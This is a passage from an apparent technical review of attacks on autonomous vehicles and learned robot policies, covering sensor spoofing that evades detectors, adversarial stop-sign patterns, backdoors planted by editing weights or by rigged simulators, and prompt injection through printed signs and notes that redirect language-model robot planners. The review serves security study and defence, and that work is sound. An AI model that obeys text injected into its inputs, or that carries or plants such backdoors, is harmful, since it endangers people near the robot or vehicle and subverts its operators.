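Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested whether false camera data could escape detection on a simulated drone that followed a ground vehicle or landed on it. The drone located the vehicle by a square printed marker. When the attacker falsified the images and other sensor data consistently, the drone moved up to 3 metres off course while following and 1 metre while landing, before the vehicle left the camera's view. Both a chi-squared detector and a trained detector raised alarms at about their normal rate of 1 per cent, but there were only ten runs per task.

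The attack was much easier to detect when only the images were false, because the satellite and motion sensors still measured the drone's real movement, which no longer matched the images. In one task, the chi-squared detector detected a 0.4-metre deviation 79 per cent of the time and the trained detector 42 per cent. Both always detected a 0.6-metre deviation. At 0.2 metres, however, the rates were only 1 and 5 per cent, so the genuine sensors limited the damage but did not prevent small deviations.

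An abrupt start also made the attack easier to detect, even when all the false data agreed. Detection rates stayed close to the false-alarm rate with an initial offset of 0.01, but rose to between 26 and 79 per cent with an offset of 0.1, depending on the task and detector.

### Why the car's perception can stay accurate

The theory also assumes that the perception network's error stays below a bound γ near normal operation. The network can remain accurate about the fake state throughout the attack, because the false images keep showing a car near the lane centre. This holds even if the real car drifts to positions near the lane edge where the network would be unreliable on true images.

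The attacker does not need to know γ, but the guarantee in the paper's theorem for modular controllers depends on it. If γ is large, the theorem may not usefully guarantee stealth. Khazraei and colleagues note that making perception worse on purpose would be a poor defence, because the car would also drive worse without an attack. Poorly made false images could also push the network's error above γ, even if the position they depict is near the lane centre.

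### Attacks from outside the vehicle

The theorem has little bearing on an attacker who can only change the road or shine light into the camera. Such an attacker would have to make every frame match the fake state as the car moves, and usually cannot alter the heading sensor's readings to agree with it. Satellite spoofing is an exception, because an attacker can transmit false positions from outside the vehicle. In the drone simulation, the attacker did this without tampering with the motion sensors.

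The theorem does not establish whether other external attacks can escape detection. The drone results suggest that when an attacker falsifies only the images, the motion sensors would often reveal a large deviation. But an external attack can succeed even if it is detected, provided the car leaves its lane before the system responds to the alarm.

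## When does a fooled perception model cause an accident?

A misread image causes an accident only if it changes how the car brakes or steers at a time when that affects whether the car crashes. In a modular self-driving car, the detector's output passes through several software stages before it affects the controls. A *tracker* joins detections from successive frames into a path for each object, a *predictor* extends that path a few seconds into the future, and a *planner* chooses a manoeuvre that avoids the predicted paths. Any of these stages can remove or enlarge an error. Most papers on hiding objects from a car report component success, such as the share of frames in which a detector misses a stop sign. They seldom measure the system-level effect, such as whether the car drives past the sign without stopping.

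### Hidden stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool stop sign detectors also make a car fail to stop. They printed signs with patterns from three published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and failing to detect it at the measured rates. The car used a tracker based on a Kalman filter, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed control.

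Averaged over distance, the attacks hid the stop sign 5 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the detector. But at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, none of them made the car run the sign in conditions where it stopped reliably without an attack.

A fooled detector can fail to cause an accident partly because the tracker keeps an object on record until the detector has missed it for R frames in a row. As with the commercial cars that remembered signs, the attack has to work many times in a row. If it has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others, its chance of hiding the sign throughout a given run of R frames is 53 per cent when R is 6, as in Apollo, but 1.5 per cent when R is 40, a setting from the research literature. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also found in simulation that attacks that worked well close to the sign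 came too late, because the tracker already had the sign on record.

Distance also matters. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v²/2a

to stop. At 30 miles an hour, with hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 metres. The attack therefore has to keep the sign off the tracker's record until the car is that close. Against one detector, the sign remained visible in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car knew about it in time.

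The 71 per cent figure is also misleading. It averages nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector never found even an unaltered sign. The detector's miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66 per cent, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for driving. They optimised the pattern only for distances between the point where the sign becomes detectable and the braking distance. They also weighted each image size by how long the sign appears at that size as a car approaches, whereas earlier attacks weighted all sizes equally. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks on three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The original attacks caused no violations at the speeds shown.

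| Detector | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Violations after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower component rate than the original attack on YOLO v2 (62 against 71 per cent), but it made the car run the sign in every test at 35 miles an hour. At 25 miles an hour it succeeded in 10 per cent of tests, and only after a further adjustment to the pattern. Higher speeds favour the attacker because the car must react from further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. This supports the earlier doubt about the slow-speed tests that Wang, Xie and colleagues ran on commercial cars.

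The original attacks sometimes succeeded. With other tracker settings and braking strengths, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in an average of 18 per cent of runs at 35 miles an hour. With Apollo's tracker settings, it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs under gentle braking and in none under hard braking. A published attack that hides a pedestrian with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in 47 per cent of runs without redesign and 82 per cent after redesign.

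Each combination had only ten runs, and the simulation dropped detections randomly and independently in each frame. Real misses probably come in clusters, because consecutive frames look alike. Clustered misses are more likely to continue until the tracker discards the object, so the simulation may have underestimated the attacks' effect.

### How a half-metre error becomes a false lane change

Prediction can enlarge an error because it multiplies a mistaken speed by time. If the tracker's record of a car is wrong by e_p in position and e_v in velocity, the predicted position after T seconds is wrong by about

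e_p + e_v T

If a car driving straight appears to drift sideways at 1 metre per second, a two-second prediction will misplace it by 2 metres.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, exploited this in cars that share perception data by radio to detect objects hidden behind obstacles. Their attacker is a legitimate member of the sharing network that sends false data, so authenticating messages does not prevent the attack. The false data shift the apparent position of a real neighbouring car by at most half a metre per frame, and the shifted outline still overlaps the true one. Over three frames, the tracking error reached about 1.4 metres, which led to a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres. The victim's software then predicted that the neighbouring car was about to cut in.

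Between 75 and 94 per cent of single-frame attacks moved the detected car to roughly the chosen place. But the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in only 19 to 50 per cent of cases in scenarios from simulated recordings, and in 7 to 11 per cent of cases in scenarios recorded on real vehicles.

The researchers could not tell from these recordings how the victim would react, so they also ran the attack in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The false lane change made the car brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, cutting its speed by about half within a second. In a second test, they shifted the apparent position of a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane, so that the lane looked clear. This delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. The runs are few, but they show that an error too small to count as a detection failure can change how a car drives.

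In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) studied the consequences of an attack without modelling the attack itself, by inserting errors directly into a detector's output in simulation. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the output for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, braking started 0.6 seconds late on average and 27 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The braking controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. Inserting a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 42 per cent of highway runs, and in most of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

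Those short phantoms suggest that the controller did little to filter out brief errors, unlike the trackers that defeated the stop-sign attacks. The paper's baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. Emergency braking was supposed to start when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. In runs without an attack, it never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet the system still braked in 6 per cent of them. The results illustrate how a controller can fail but are weak evidence of how often that would happen.

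### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues turned their survey of sensor attacks into a *System Error Propagation Graph*, which maps the routes from an attack to physical harm. Each node is a physical attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. An error spreads along a link between nodes only if it meets that link's conditions. A link can join more than two nodes, as when camera and LiDAR errors combine into one fused detection.

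Most conditions concern a few attributes of the error:

- **Precision** is how closely the attacker controls the error. Weather, aiming errors or ignorance of the target's software reduce it.
- **Continuity** is how consistently the error lasts from frame to frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames can have at most medium continuity.
- **Distance** is how far the false event is from the victim. Braking and collisions require it to be close.

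The rules also describe how later stages change these attributes. Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high because it bridges missed frames. Prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one because it extends an object's path towards the victim.

The researchers' main example is a LiDAR attack that makes a car brake for a vehicle that does not exist. The direct route, creating a phantom just in front of the car, is difficult because a nearby object needs a dense and accurate set of false points. The graph contains a longer route that avoids the problem:

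1. The attacker creates a phantom car at medium range and moves it slightly in each scan.
2. The detector reports the phantom in most frames, and it survives fusion if the LiDAR outweighs the camera.
3. The tracker joins these reports into a continuous path.
4. The predictor extends the path into the victim's lane, which creates a close conflict.
5. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

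Suppose the phantom is 20 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts towards the car's lane at 1.5 metres per second. In two seconds it would move 3 metres, nearly a full lane width, so the planner may brake now even though the phantom is still in the next lane.

This route may be harder to achieve with existing equipment than Zhang, Luo and colleagues believe. The shapes that Sato and colleagues drew on an older LiDAR jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. At ten scans a second, this is an apparent speed of 3.5 metres per second, more than twice the intended drift. The tracker would have to smooth out the jumps without losing the drift. The collaborative-driving experiment supports the later steps of the route, but its attacker used a data link and did not have to aim a laser.

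Actual driving software can block other routes from a fooled model to an accident. Apollo uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes. It may also skip prediction for objects that hardly move. One published attack makes a predictor expect a parked car to pull out, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would not make a prediction for a parked car. A test that only connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor would miss this protection.

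Two experts built each graph independently and then resolved their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of attacks they had published or knew well, and on each measure of accuracy at least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct. Only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. The graph can therefore help identify which routes are open, but it gives no probability that an attack will succeed.

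The team used it to propose 12 new attacks and tried three on nuScenes recordings. In the first, they switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the predictor to use, so the vehicle had no predicted path. In the second, an error of less than a metre in the victim's estimate of its own position made another vehicle appear likely to accelerate towards it. In the third, they delayed the LiDAR data by a second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The researchers inserted all these errors into recorded data and present the results as illustrations, which don't establish how often a physical attack would work or how a car would respond.

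### When one sensor outvotes the others

A second sensor often stops an error from spreading. If false pulses erase a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. In the graph, an error therefore passes through sensor fusion only if the corrupted sensor dominates the combined result.

A simple calculation shows how dominance can change. Suppose a car combines a satellite position with one from LiDAR and a map, and weights each by its reliability. If their typical errors are σ_G and σ_L, the satellite position receives the weight

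w = (1/σ_G²) / (1/σ_G² + 1/σ_L²)

With errors of 1 metre for the satellite and 0.1 metres for the LiDAR, the satellite's weight w is about 1 per cent, and a false satellite shift of 10 metres moves the combined position by only 10 centimetres. On a road with few landmarks, the LiDAR error might grow to 2 metres. The satellite's weight then rises to 80 per cent, and the same false shift moves the combined position by 8 metres.

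An attacker can wait until falsified signals can override more reliable sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe how Shen and colleagues (2020) did this with satellite signals and drove the estimated position off course despite sensor fusion. Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) falsified only LiDAR data, but chose a region where LiDAR dominated the fused detection. Cao and colleagues (2021) attacked the camera and LiDAR at once with a physical object that neither system detected.

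How much fusion helps also depends on its rule for disagreements. A car that reacts to an object when either sensor reports it is hard to blind but easy to stop with a phantom, and requiring both sensors to report it reverses that trade-off. Learned fusion models combine the sensors' data inside a neural network, so there may be no explicit rule to inspect. They also depend on accurate timing. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulation in which LiDAR messages with wrong timestamps led, in the worst case, to a head-on collision.

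Benchmarks show that sensor fusion makes systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor, but researchers have seldom tested attacks on systems that use it. Of the 59 detection and localisation attacks in the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, only four had been tested against a system with fusion. The success rates of the other 55 may therefore overstate how well those attacks would work on cars that combine sensors.

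### Driving without separate stages

The graph excludes end-to-end driving systems and systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. These systems may have no separate detector or tracker whose errors could serve as nodes. The collaborative-driving study also excludes end-to-end systems.

There is also a gap between attack success and driving outcomes for planners that learn to drive end to end. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested an adversarial patch on four such planners, using recorded driving logs. On one log, the patch had a 100 per cent success rate against all four. The collision rate rose from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent for two of them and from 8.3 to 25 per cent for a third. A patch with a random texture also had a 100 per cent success rate against one planner but did not change its collision rate. Without that control, a reader could have mistaken a harmless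 change in the planner's output for a successful attack.

Closed-loop tests need a baseline from a normal run because small differences grow as a car drives, even without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks vision-language-action models for driving, therefore subtracts the deviation in a normal run from the deviation under attack. It counts an attack as successful only if the average excess over a series of consecutive steps is large.

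Attack evaluations need to report collision rates separately, because a combined driving score could make an attack that merely stops the car look more harmful than one that causes a crash. *AD²* (2026) evaluates camera attacks on end-to-end driving with a common measure that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for colliding with another vehicle is 0.6, so a car that hits one and finishes the route scores 60, while a car that stops safely halfway scores 50.

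### Do attack rates overstate the danger?

Fooling a self-driving car's stop-sign detector does not necessarily cause an accident. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that detectors miss some ordinary signs and that a sign may be absent, so the car has to handle a junction safely without seeing one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues likewise note that sign attacks assume the car has no map data to fall back on.

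This argument is good for signs but weaker for other targets. No map shows where a pedestrian will step into the road, and the T-shirt attack caused collisions without being redesigned. Lane keeping may also have less protection, since a false lane line can affect the steering without first being tracked as an object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contrasts the failed stop-sign attacks with the road patches in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, which could make a car leave its lane before a driver had time to react.

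The redesigned attacks show that a system-level test in which no attack succeeds does not prove safety either. The original patterns failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, and correcting this was enough to make the car run the sign. A fair test needs an attacker who optimises for the driving outcome. Most tests of this kind have taken place in simulation, and the collision with an inflatable car in Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' LiDAR experiments is one of the few physical results.

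### Cheaper routes that component tests miss

Some attacks don't require a perception error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues (2022), who found cases where an ordinary object makes a cautious planner brake or take a detour. The detector identifies the object correctly, so a perception test would record no failure.

An attacker may also reach a goal in several steps. The preliminary paper *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) models a car as a *state machine*, which is always in one of a few operating states, such as lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking or stopped. Different trained models matter in different states. For example, the car needs to detect lanes on a motorway and kerbs when parking.

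In each state s, the attacker tries to force an action a and succeeds with probability α. Otherwise the car behaves as usual. The chance that the next state is s′ is therefore

α × [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × (the usual chance of s′)

This makes the attack a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Solving it gives the attacker's best action in every state.

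Suppose an attacker wants a lane-keeping car to stop, and has one attempt at each step. They can make it decelerate with probability 0.9, but can then make it stop with probability only 0.1. Alternatively, they can make it begin parking with probability 0.5 and then stop with probability 0.8. If failed attempts achieve nothing, the first route works 9 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Someone who tested only the lane-keeping state would rank forced deceleration as the greater threat.

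The best attack in one state can thus depend on the vulnerability of models the car isn't using yet, and it also depends on how the car normally behaves. In Choi and colleagues' example, one false obstacle can stop a car tuned to brake for hazards, but a car tuned to overtake would drive around it, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues assume in their model that the attacker knows the whole state machine and every success probability, and that a failed attempt leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. They acknowledge that a real attempt might instead cause some third action, and they have not tested the model on a real system. The states in their example also leave out speed and distance, so "decelerating" covers both a car 50 metres from an obstacle and one 5 metres away. The stop-sign tests show that this difference can decide whether an attack works.

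## What does a control attack look like when the controller is learned?

A control attack changes the controller itself, not the information it receives. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has broken into the computer that runs a car's anti-lock brakes and can change the controller's gains, its set point (the value it is supposed to maintain) or its output.

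A one-variable version of the lane-keeping car shows the effect of the first two changes. Suppose steering changes the offset x directly:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K(x(k) − r)

Here K is the gain and r is the set point, normally 0. Each step multiplies the remaining error, x − r, by 1 − K. With K = 0.5, the error halves at each step. If the attacker raises K to 2.1, the multiplier becomes −1.1, and the car swings from side to side, each swing 10% wider than the last. If the attacker instead sets r to 0.8 metres, the car settles 0.8 metres from the lane centre.

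An engineer who reads the controller's memory afterwards can compare both numbers with the design documents. Even without them, the engineer can show with a short calculation that K = 2.1 makes the loop unstable. Altered logic, as in Stuxnet, takes longer to find, but it is still code that a person can read.

A learned policy may have millions of weights, and usually none of them is a gain, a set point or a rule. Each conventional attack still has a counterpart:

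| Conventional attack | Counterpart in a learned policy | What an engineer can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change a gain | Edit the weights or the scaling of the inputs | Differences from a trusted copy, if one exists |
| Falsify the data used for tuning | Poison the training data or the simulator | The data and software, if someone kept them |
| Add a rule that applies only in one condition | Plant a backdoor | Behaviour when the trigger is present, if someone can find the trigger |
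| Change the set point | Change the reward in training or the instruction in operation | The reward code or a log of instructions |

### Editing a trained model

Input scaling is the simplest target. Many policies subtract a stored average from each reading and divide the result by a stored spread, because networks train better on inputs of similar size. Suppose the lane-keeping policy uses an average offset of 0 and a spread of 0.5 metres. If an attacker changes the spread to 1 metre, the network receives half the correct scaled offset and usually steers too weakly, as it would with a lower gain. If the attacker instead changes the average to 0.8 metres, the network's input is zero when the car is 0.8 metres off centre, which has the same effect as a false set point. An engineer can check these two numbers as easily as a conventional gain.

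Edited weights are harder to recognise. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called InfrectroRL that turns one neuron in each layer of a trained network into a switch. The attacker needs the model's file but no training data. The first neuron depends only on a small group of pixels and activates only when they match a pattern the attacker chose.

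For example, suppose the pattern is nine white pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. The neuron adds the nine values, subtracts 8.9 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The full pattern gives 0.1, but pixels with an average brightness below about 0.99 give zero. Later layers amplify the 0.1 until it determines the action.

Vyas and colleagues tested the attack on policies that play six Atari video games. With the pattern present, the policies took the attacker's chosen action at least 99 per cent of the time. Without it, they kept their full scores in three games but only 85 to 94 per cent in the other three, so a developer who knew the original scores might have noticed. Video games suit this attack because the attacker can set exact pixels, whereas a robot's camera would see a printed pattern at changing positions, sizes and brightness.

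### How a policy learns a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the policy's input contains a particular *trigger*. An attacker who controls training can plant one by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss on the normal task + λ × average distance between π(õ) and a*

Here π is the policy, õ is an observation containing the trigger, a* is the attacker's chosen action, and λ weights the second term. The two terms apply to different inputs, so a large network can make both small. It can learn an internal feature that stays near zero in ordinary images and becomes large when the trigger appears, much like the switch that Vyas and colleagues build by hand.

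The attacker can use several triggers, each paired with its own action, as in *UNIDOOR* (2025). In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the attacker instead designs the policy and trigger to maximise a separate reward, which gives the policy a hidden goal. The policy must also stay close to the best possible performance on its normal task.

Ordinary tests measure only the first term. If the trigger never appears in a test, the backdoor does not affect the results, however many miles the car drives. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, because nine pixels with 256 brightness levels each already have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, and a trigger could also be an object, a sound or a sequence of events.

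### A backdoor planted by a simulator

Engineers often train policies in simulators that other people wrote. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, show that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor even if its developer cannot see or change the rewards. Their attack, Daze, relies on the fact that random actions are a poor strategy in almost any useful task. It works as follows:

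1. In a small share of training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the policy's observation.
2. If the policy responds with the attacker's action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the policy choose again, at no cost.
3. If the policy responds differently, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones.

Suppose a good action earns 1 point, a random action earns nothing, and the random period lasts eight steps. The controller then loses no points by taking the attacker's action, but loses eight by responding in any other way. An algorithm that maximises reward therefore learns to take the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears.

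Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the rigged simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears, and is also the best policy in the unmodified simulator. In this ideal case, no test of normal performance can reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes that random actions are never optimal and that the trigger never occurs in normal operation. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the result also needs experimental support.

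The researchers first tried three standard simulated control tasks and put the trigger in 1 per cent of training steps. The poisoned policies took an action close to the attacker's in 92.4 to 98.5 per cent of triggered states. In normal operation on one task, a running robot, they scored 1,628, compared with 1,736 for clean policies. That gap is about the size of the usual variation between training runs, so a developer could easily miss it. The trigger in these tasks was an artificial flag added to the input, which is easier to detect than a pattern in an image.

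They then used depth-camera images to train a wheeled robot to cross an intersection and another robot to carry a ball to a table. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 92 to 93 per cent of triggered states. On real hardware, the first robot accelerated into another robot when the trigger appeared, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These runs show that the backdoor can carry over from simulation to a real robot.

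### What a signature can prove

A developer can sign a model's file so that a car will load it only if it hasn't been altered since. This detects an attacker who edits the weights after signing. But if the developer trains a policy in a malicious simulator, or builds a product on an edited model downloaded from a public repository, the file already contains the backdoor when it is signed, so it passes the car's check.

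Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues also describe TrojanentRL, which hides malicious code in the part of the training software that stores the policy's experience. A developer who discards the weights and trains a new network with the same software plants the backdoor again. This attack was less reliable than editing the weights, with success rates of 23 to 31 per cent in three games and 97 to 100 per cent in the other three.

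Checking a signature also does not detect changes made after the file has loaded. Longari and colleagues point out that secure boot, which checks software when a device starts, does not stop an attacker who exploits a memory error while the program is running. The same kind of attack could change a policy's weights in memory.

### A floor patch that redirects a real robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye et al., 2026) measured a backdoor's success on a physical TurtleBot3, a small robot that navigates with a camera and a LiDAR. The trigger, a printed patch on the floor, changes the camera image but not the LiDAR scan, which varies with the robot's surroundings. A backdoor that responds only to particular combinations of image and scan would therefore often fail.

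The researchers addressed this by training the policy on many versions of the patch instead of one. They altered only the 5 per cent of training steps with the largest *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average. These steps have the most influence on what the policy learns.

With the patch on its route, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as turning right or driving straight at an obstacle, in 83.5 per cent of trials. Three earlier backdoor methods achieved 21.3 to 57 per cent on the same robot. Without the patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean policy. A tester who ran each policy 100 times could not tell this 2-point gap from chance, which would typically shift the difference by about 4 points.

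The 83.5 per cent figure also counts turning or stopping as success, so it is not a collision rate. The attack may also need more access than the paper's threat model allows, which is the ability to alter a small part of the training data. The method adds the attacker's objective to the training process and trains the patch generator alongside the policy, which suggests that the attacker also controls the training code.

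### Attacks through what the policy observes

An attacker with no access to training can still exploit a policy's mistakes. Sandy Huang and colleagues studied this early on, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). The gradient method behind adversarial patches also works on policies, but the attacker's aim changes. An attack on a classifier looks for a wrong label, whereas an attack on a policy looks for an action with bad consequences. The attacker can choose a small change δ to the observation o that minimises

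Q(s, π(o + δ))

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after action a in state s. A slight steering error on an empty road costs little, because feedback corrects it, but the same error beside a lorry may cause a crash. An attacker who can act only briefly should therefore wait for a state in which one bad action matters.

A learned policy, like a learned detector, can respond disproportionately to a small change in its input. Near an obstacle, for instance, it may steer left for one image and right for an almost identical one.

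The attacker can also leave the sensors alone and act as another agent in the scene. A driving policy trained among ordinary drivers may respond badly to a car that brakes, drifts and hesitates in an unusual combination, because the encounter can put the policy in states that were rare in training. Every measurement is genuine, so neither authentication nor a residual test would detect the attack.

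An attacker can use reinforcement learning to search for behaviour that makes the victim's controller fail. The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train a second policy that is rewarded when the victim fails. This requires many trial runs against the victim or a good copy, but not the victim's weights. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) introduced the term "adversarial policy" for this kind of attacker. On a real road, the attacker's car is also constrained by physics and must stay near the victim, which limits the behaviours available and may put the attacker at risk.

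A planted backdoor can work in a similar way. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes triggers that are sequences of actions over several time steps, which another agent could perform in view of the victim. The trigger might make the victim lose a competitive game more often. In a team of robots, one robot's triggered behaviour can also disrupt the others.

### Instructions as false set points

When a robot takes orders in ordinary language, those orders are its set point. Vision-language-action models, and language-model planners that leave the motion to other software, may treat text in a camera image or a message as part of their instructions. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, placing an instruction in input the model will process. The attack does not change the model's weights, so checking the model's file cannot detect it.

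The residual test does not detect a changed set point either. If someone changes r in the one-variable car, the controller steers towards the new value and the car moves as predicted. Checking the command against the control law would help only if the monitor had the correct set point. A robot that has to interpret a spoken request in an unfamiliar room may have no correct set point written down in advance.

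In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and colours of printed signs to redirect vision-language models. Their attacker knows the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and can query the model beforehand, but has no access to the robot's software. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a false sign on it.

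They also tested printed signs with a small robot car blocked by another vehicle. They appear to have scored the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, rather than actual collisions. GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 88 to 93 per cent of cases with a sign and 4 per cent without one. In one response, it mentioned the risk of a collision but still took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

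*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler notes, not optimised for a particular model. Three models used photographs of a real workspace to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Across 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 29 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The models ran at their least random setting, so the ten repeats of each condition provide much less evidence than ten independent trials.

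More detailed commands did not protect the robot. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41 per cent of the time when the operator stated the full sorting rule, compared with 21 per cent when the command named only the destination. In almost every successful attack, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had read it correctly but given it authority it should not have had.

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested whether an injected instruction could sustain a sequence of actions. GPT-4o-mini controlled one or more robots in a simulated kitchen, and the attacker added text either to the task or to a robot's observations. With three of the attack styles, text in the observations led the robot to complete 63 per cent of the steps in a two-step harmful goal, but 15 per cent in a four-step one. With the same styles, the robot completed 45 per cent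 of the steps in the four-step goal when the text was in the task, which the planning module also reads.

| Experiment | How the attacker delivers the text | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, simulated drone | Optimised sign on a roof | Lands on the hazardous roof | 92% |
| Burbano and colleagues, robot car | Optimised sign on or beside an obstacle | Model orders the car forward | 88–93% (GPT-4o), 42–54% (InternVL) |
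| Samarakoon and colleagues, sorting arm | Plain printed note | Plan matches the attacker's aim | 5–29% |
| Nagaraja and colleagues, kitchen robot | Text inserted into its observations | Share of harmful steps completed | 63% (two steps), 15% (four steps) |

These rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems by security. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The gap between 5 and 29 per cent on the same notes shows how much the choice of model can matter.

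Injected text can also affect robots that never receive it. When Nagaraja and colleagues added text only to the observations of a robot called Alice, its teammate Bob performed harmful actions in all five runs. Alice performed none when they added the text only to Bob's observations. The language model chose both robots' actions in a single call, so its input included Alice's text when it chose Bob's actions.

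The paper attributes the asymmetry to the order of the robots in the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches Bob's text. This is doubtful, because a language model normally processes the whole prompt before it writes its first action. The model may have tended to give the extra job to the second robot. Bob also performed more of the harmful actions when both robots received the text.

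The evidence on vision-language-action models is less direct. Samarakoon and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) gained complete control of robots run by these models by adapting *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training. These models can turn an instruction into motion without first writing a plan, which leaves less for a person or another program to check.

A robot cannot simply ignore all text, because some signs matter. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm, controlled by GPT-4o, that picked up a toy despite a handwritten warning that its paint was wet. In another test, words in a nearby artwork made the same model refuse a legitimate request.

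### Can low-level limits contain the damage?

Conventional controllers usually carry out a learned policy's commands, and limits on speed, force or steering block extreme ones. OpenPilot's limit on steering changes, for example, stopped a single misread frame from turning the wheels sharply. One could therefore object that a compromised policy can behave badly only within bounds that engineers have already judged safe.

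The experiments support this only for harm that requires an extreme command. A speed limit would have made the crash at the intersection less severe, since halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. But accelerating is a normal action for that robot, so a limit that still lets it do its job might not prevent the collision.

Small commands can also add up. At 30 metres per second, a car heading one degree off course crosses the 90 centimetres between its side and the lane line in less than two seconds. A limit strict enough to forbid a one-degree change of heading would also prevent ordinary steering.

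When the attacker changes the goal, accurate low-level control can help the attack. The simulated drone reached the wrong roof without any dangerous manoeuvre, and limits on its speed or tilt would not have changed its destination. The sorting arm moves as safely to the wrong basket as to the right one.

In the kitchen simulation, the robots completed nearly every harmful action the language model attempted. The share attempted exceeded the share completed by only 2 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that limits don't help, however, because Nagaraja and colleagues assumed a system without safety filters, and the simulator treats breaking an object as a single command. A real arm with a force limit might not have broken the mug.

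A limit can do more if it depends on the situation, such as a rule that stops a robot when an obstacle is too close. This might have prevented the TurtleBot3 from driving into an obstacle, because the floor patch did not affect its LiDAR, but the experiment did not test it. The rule would have to run outside the learned policy and use a sensor whose readings the attacker cannot falsify.

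## What does actuator tampering do to a learned policy?

An actuator attack leaves the policy itself intact. If the policy commands u, the plant receives

u′ = u + d

where d is the attacker's disturbance. The attacker can also replace u with an unrelated command.

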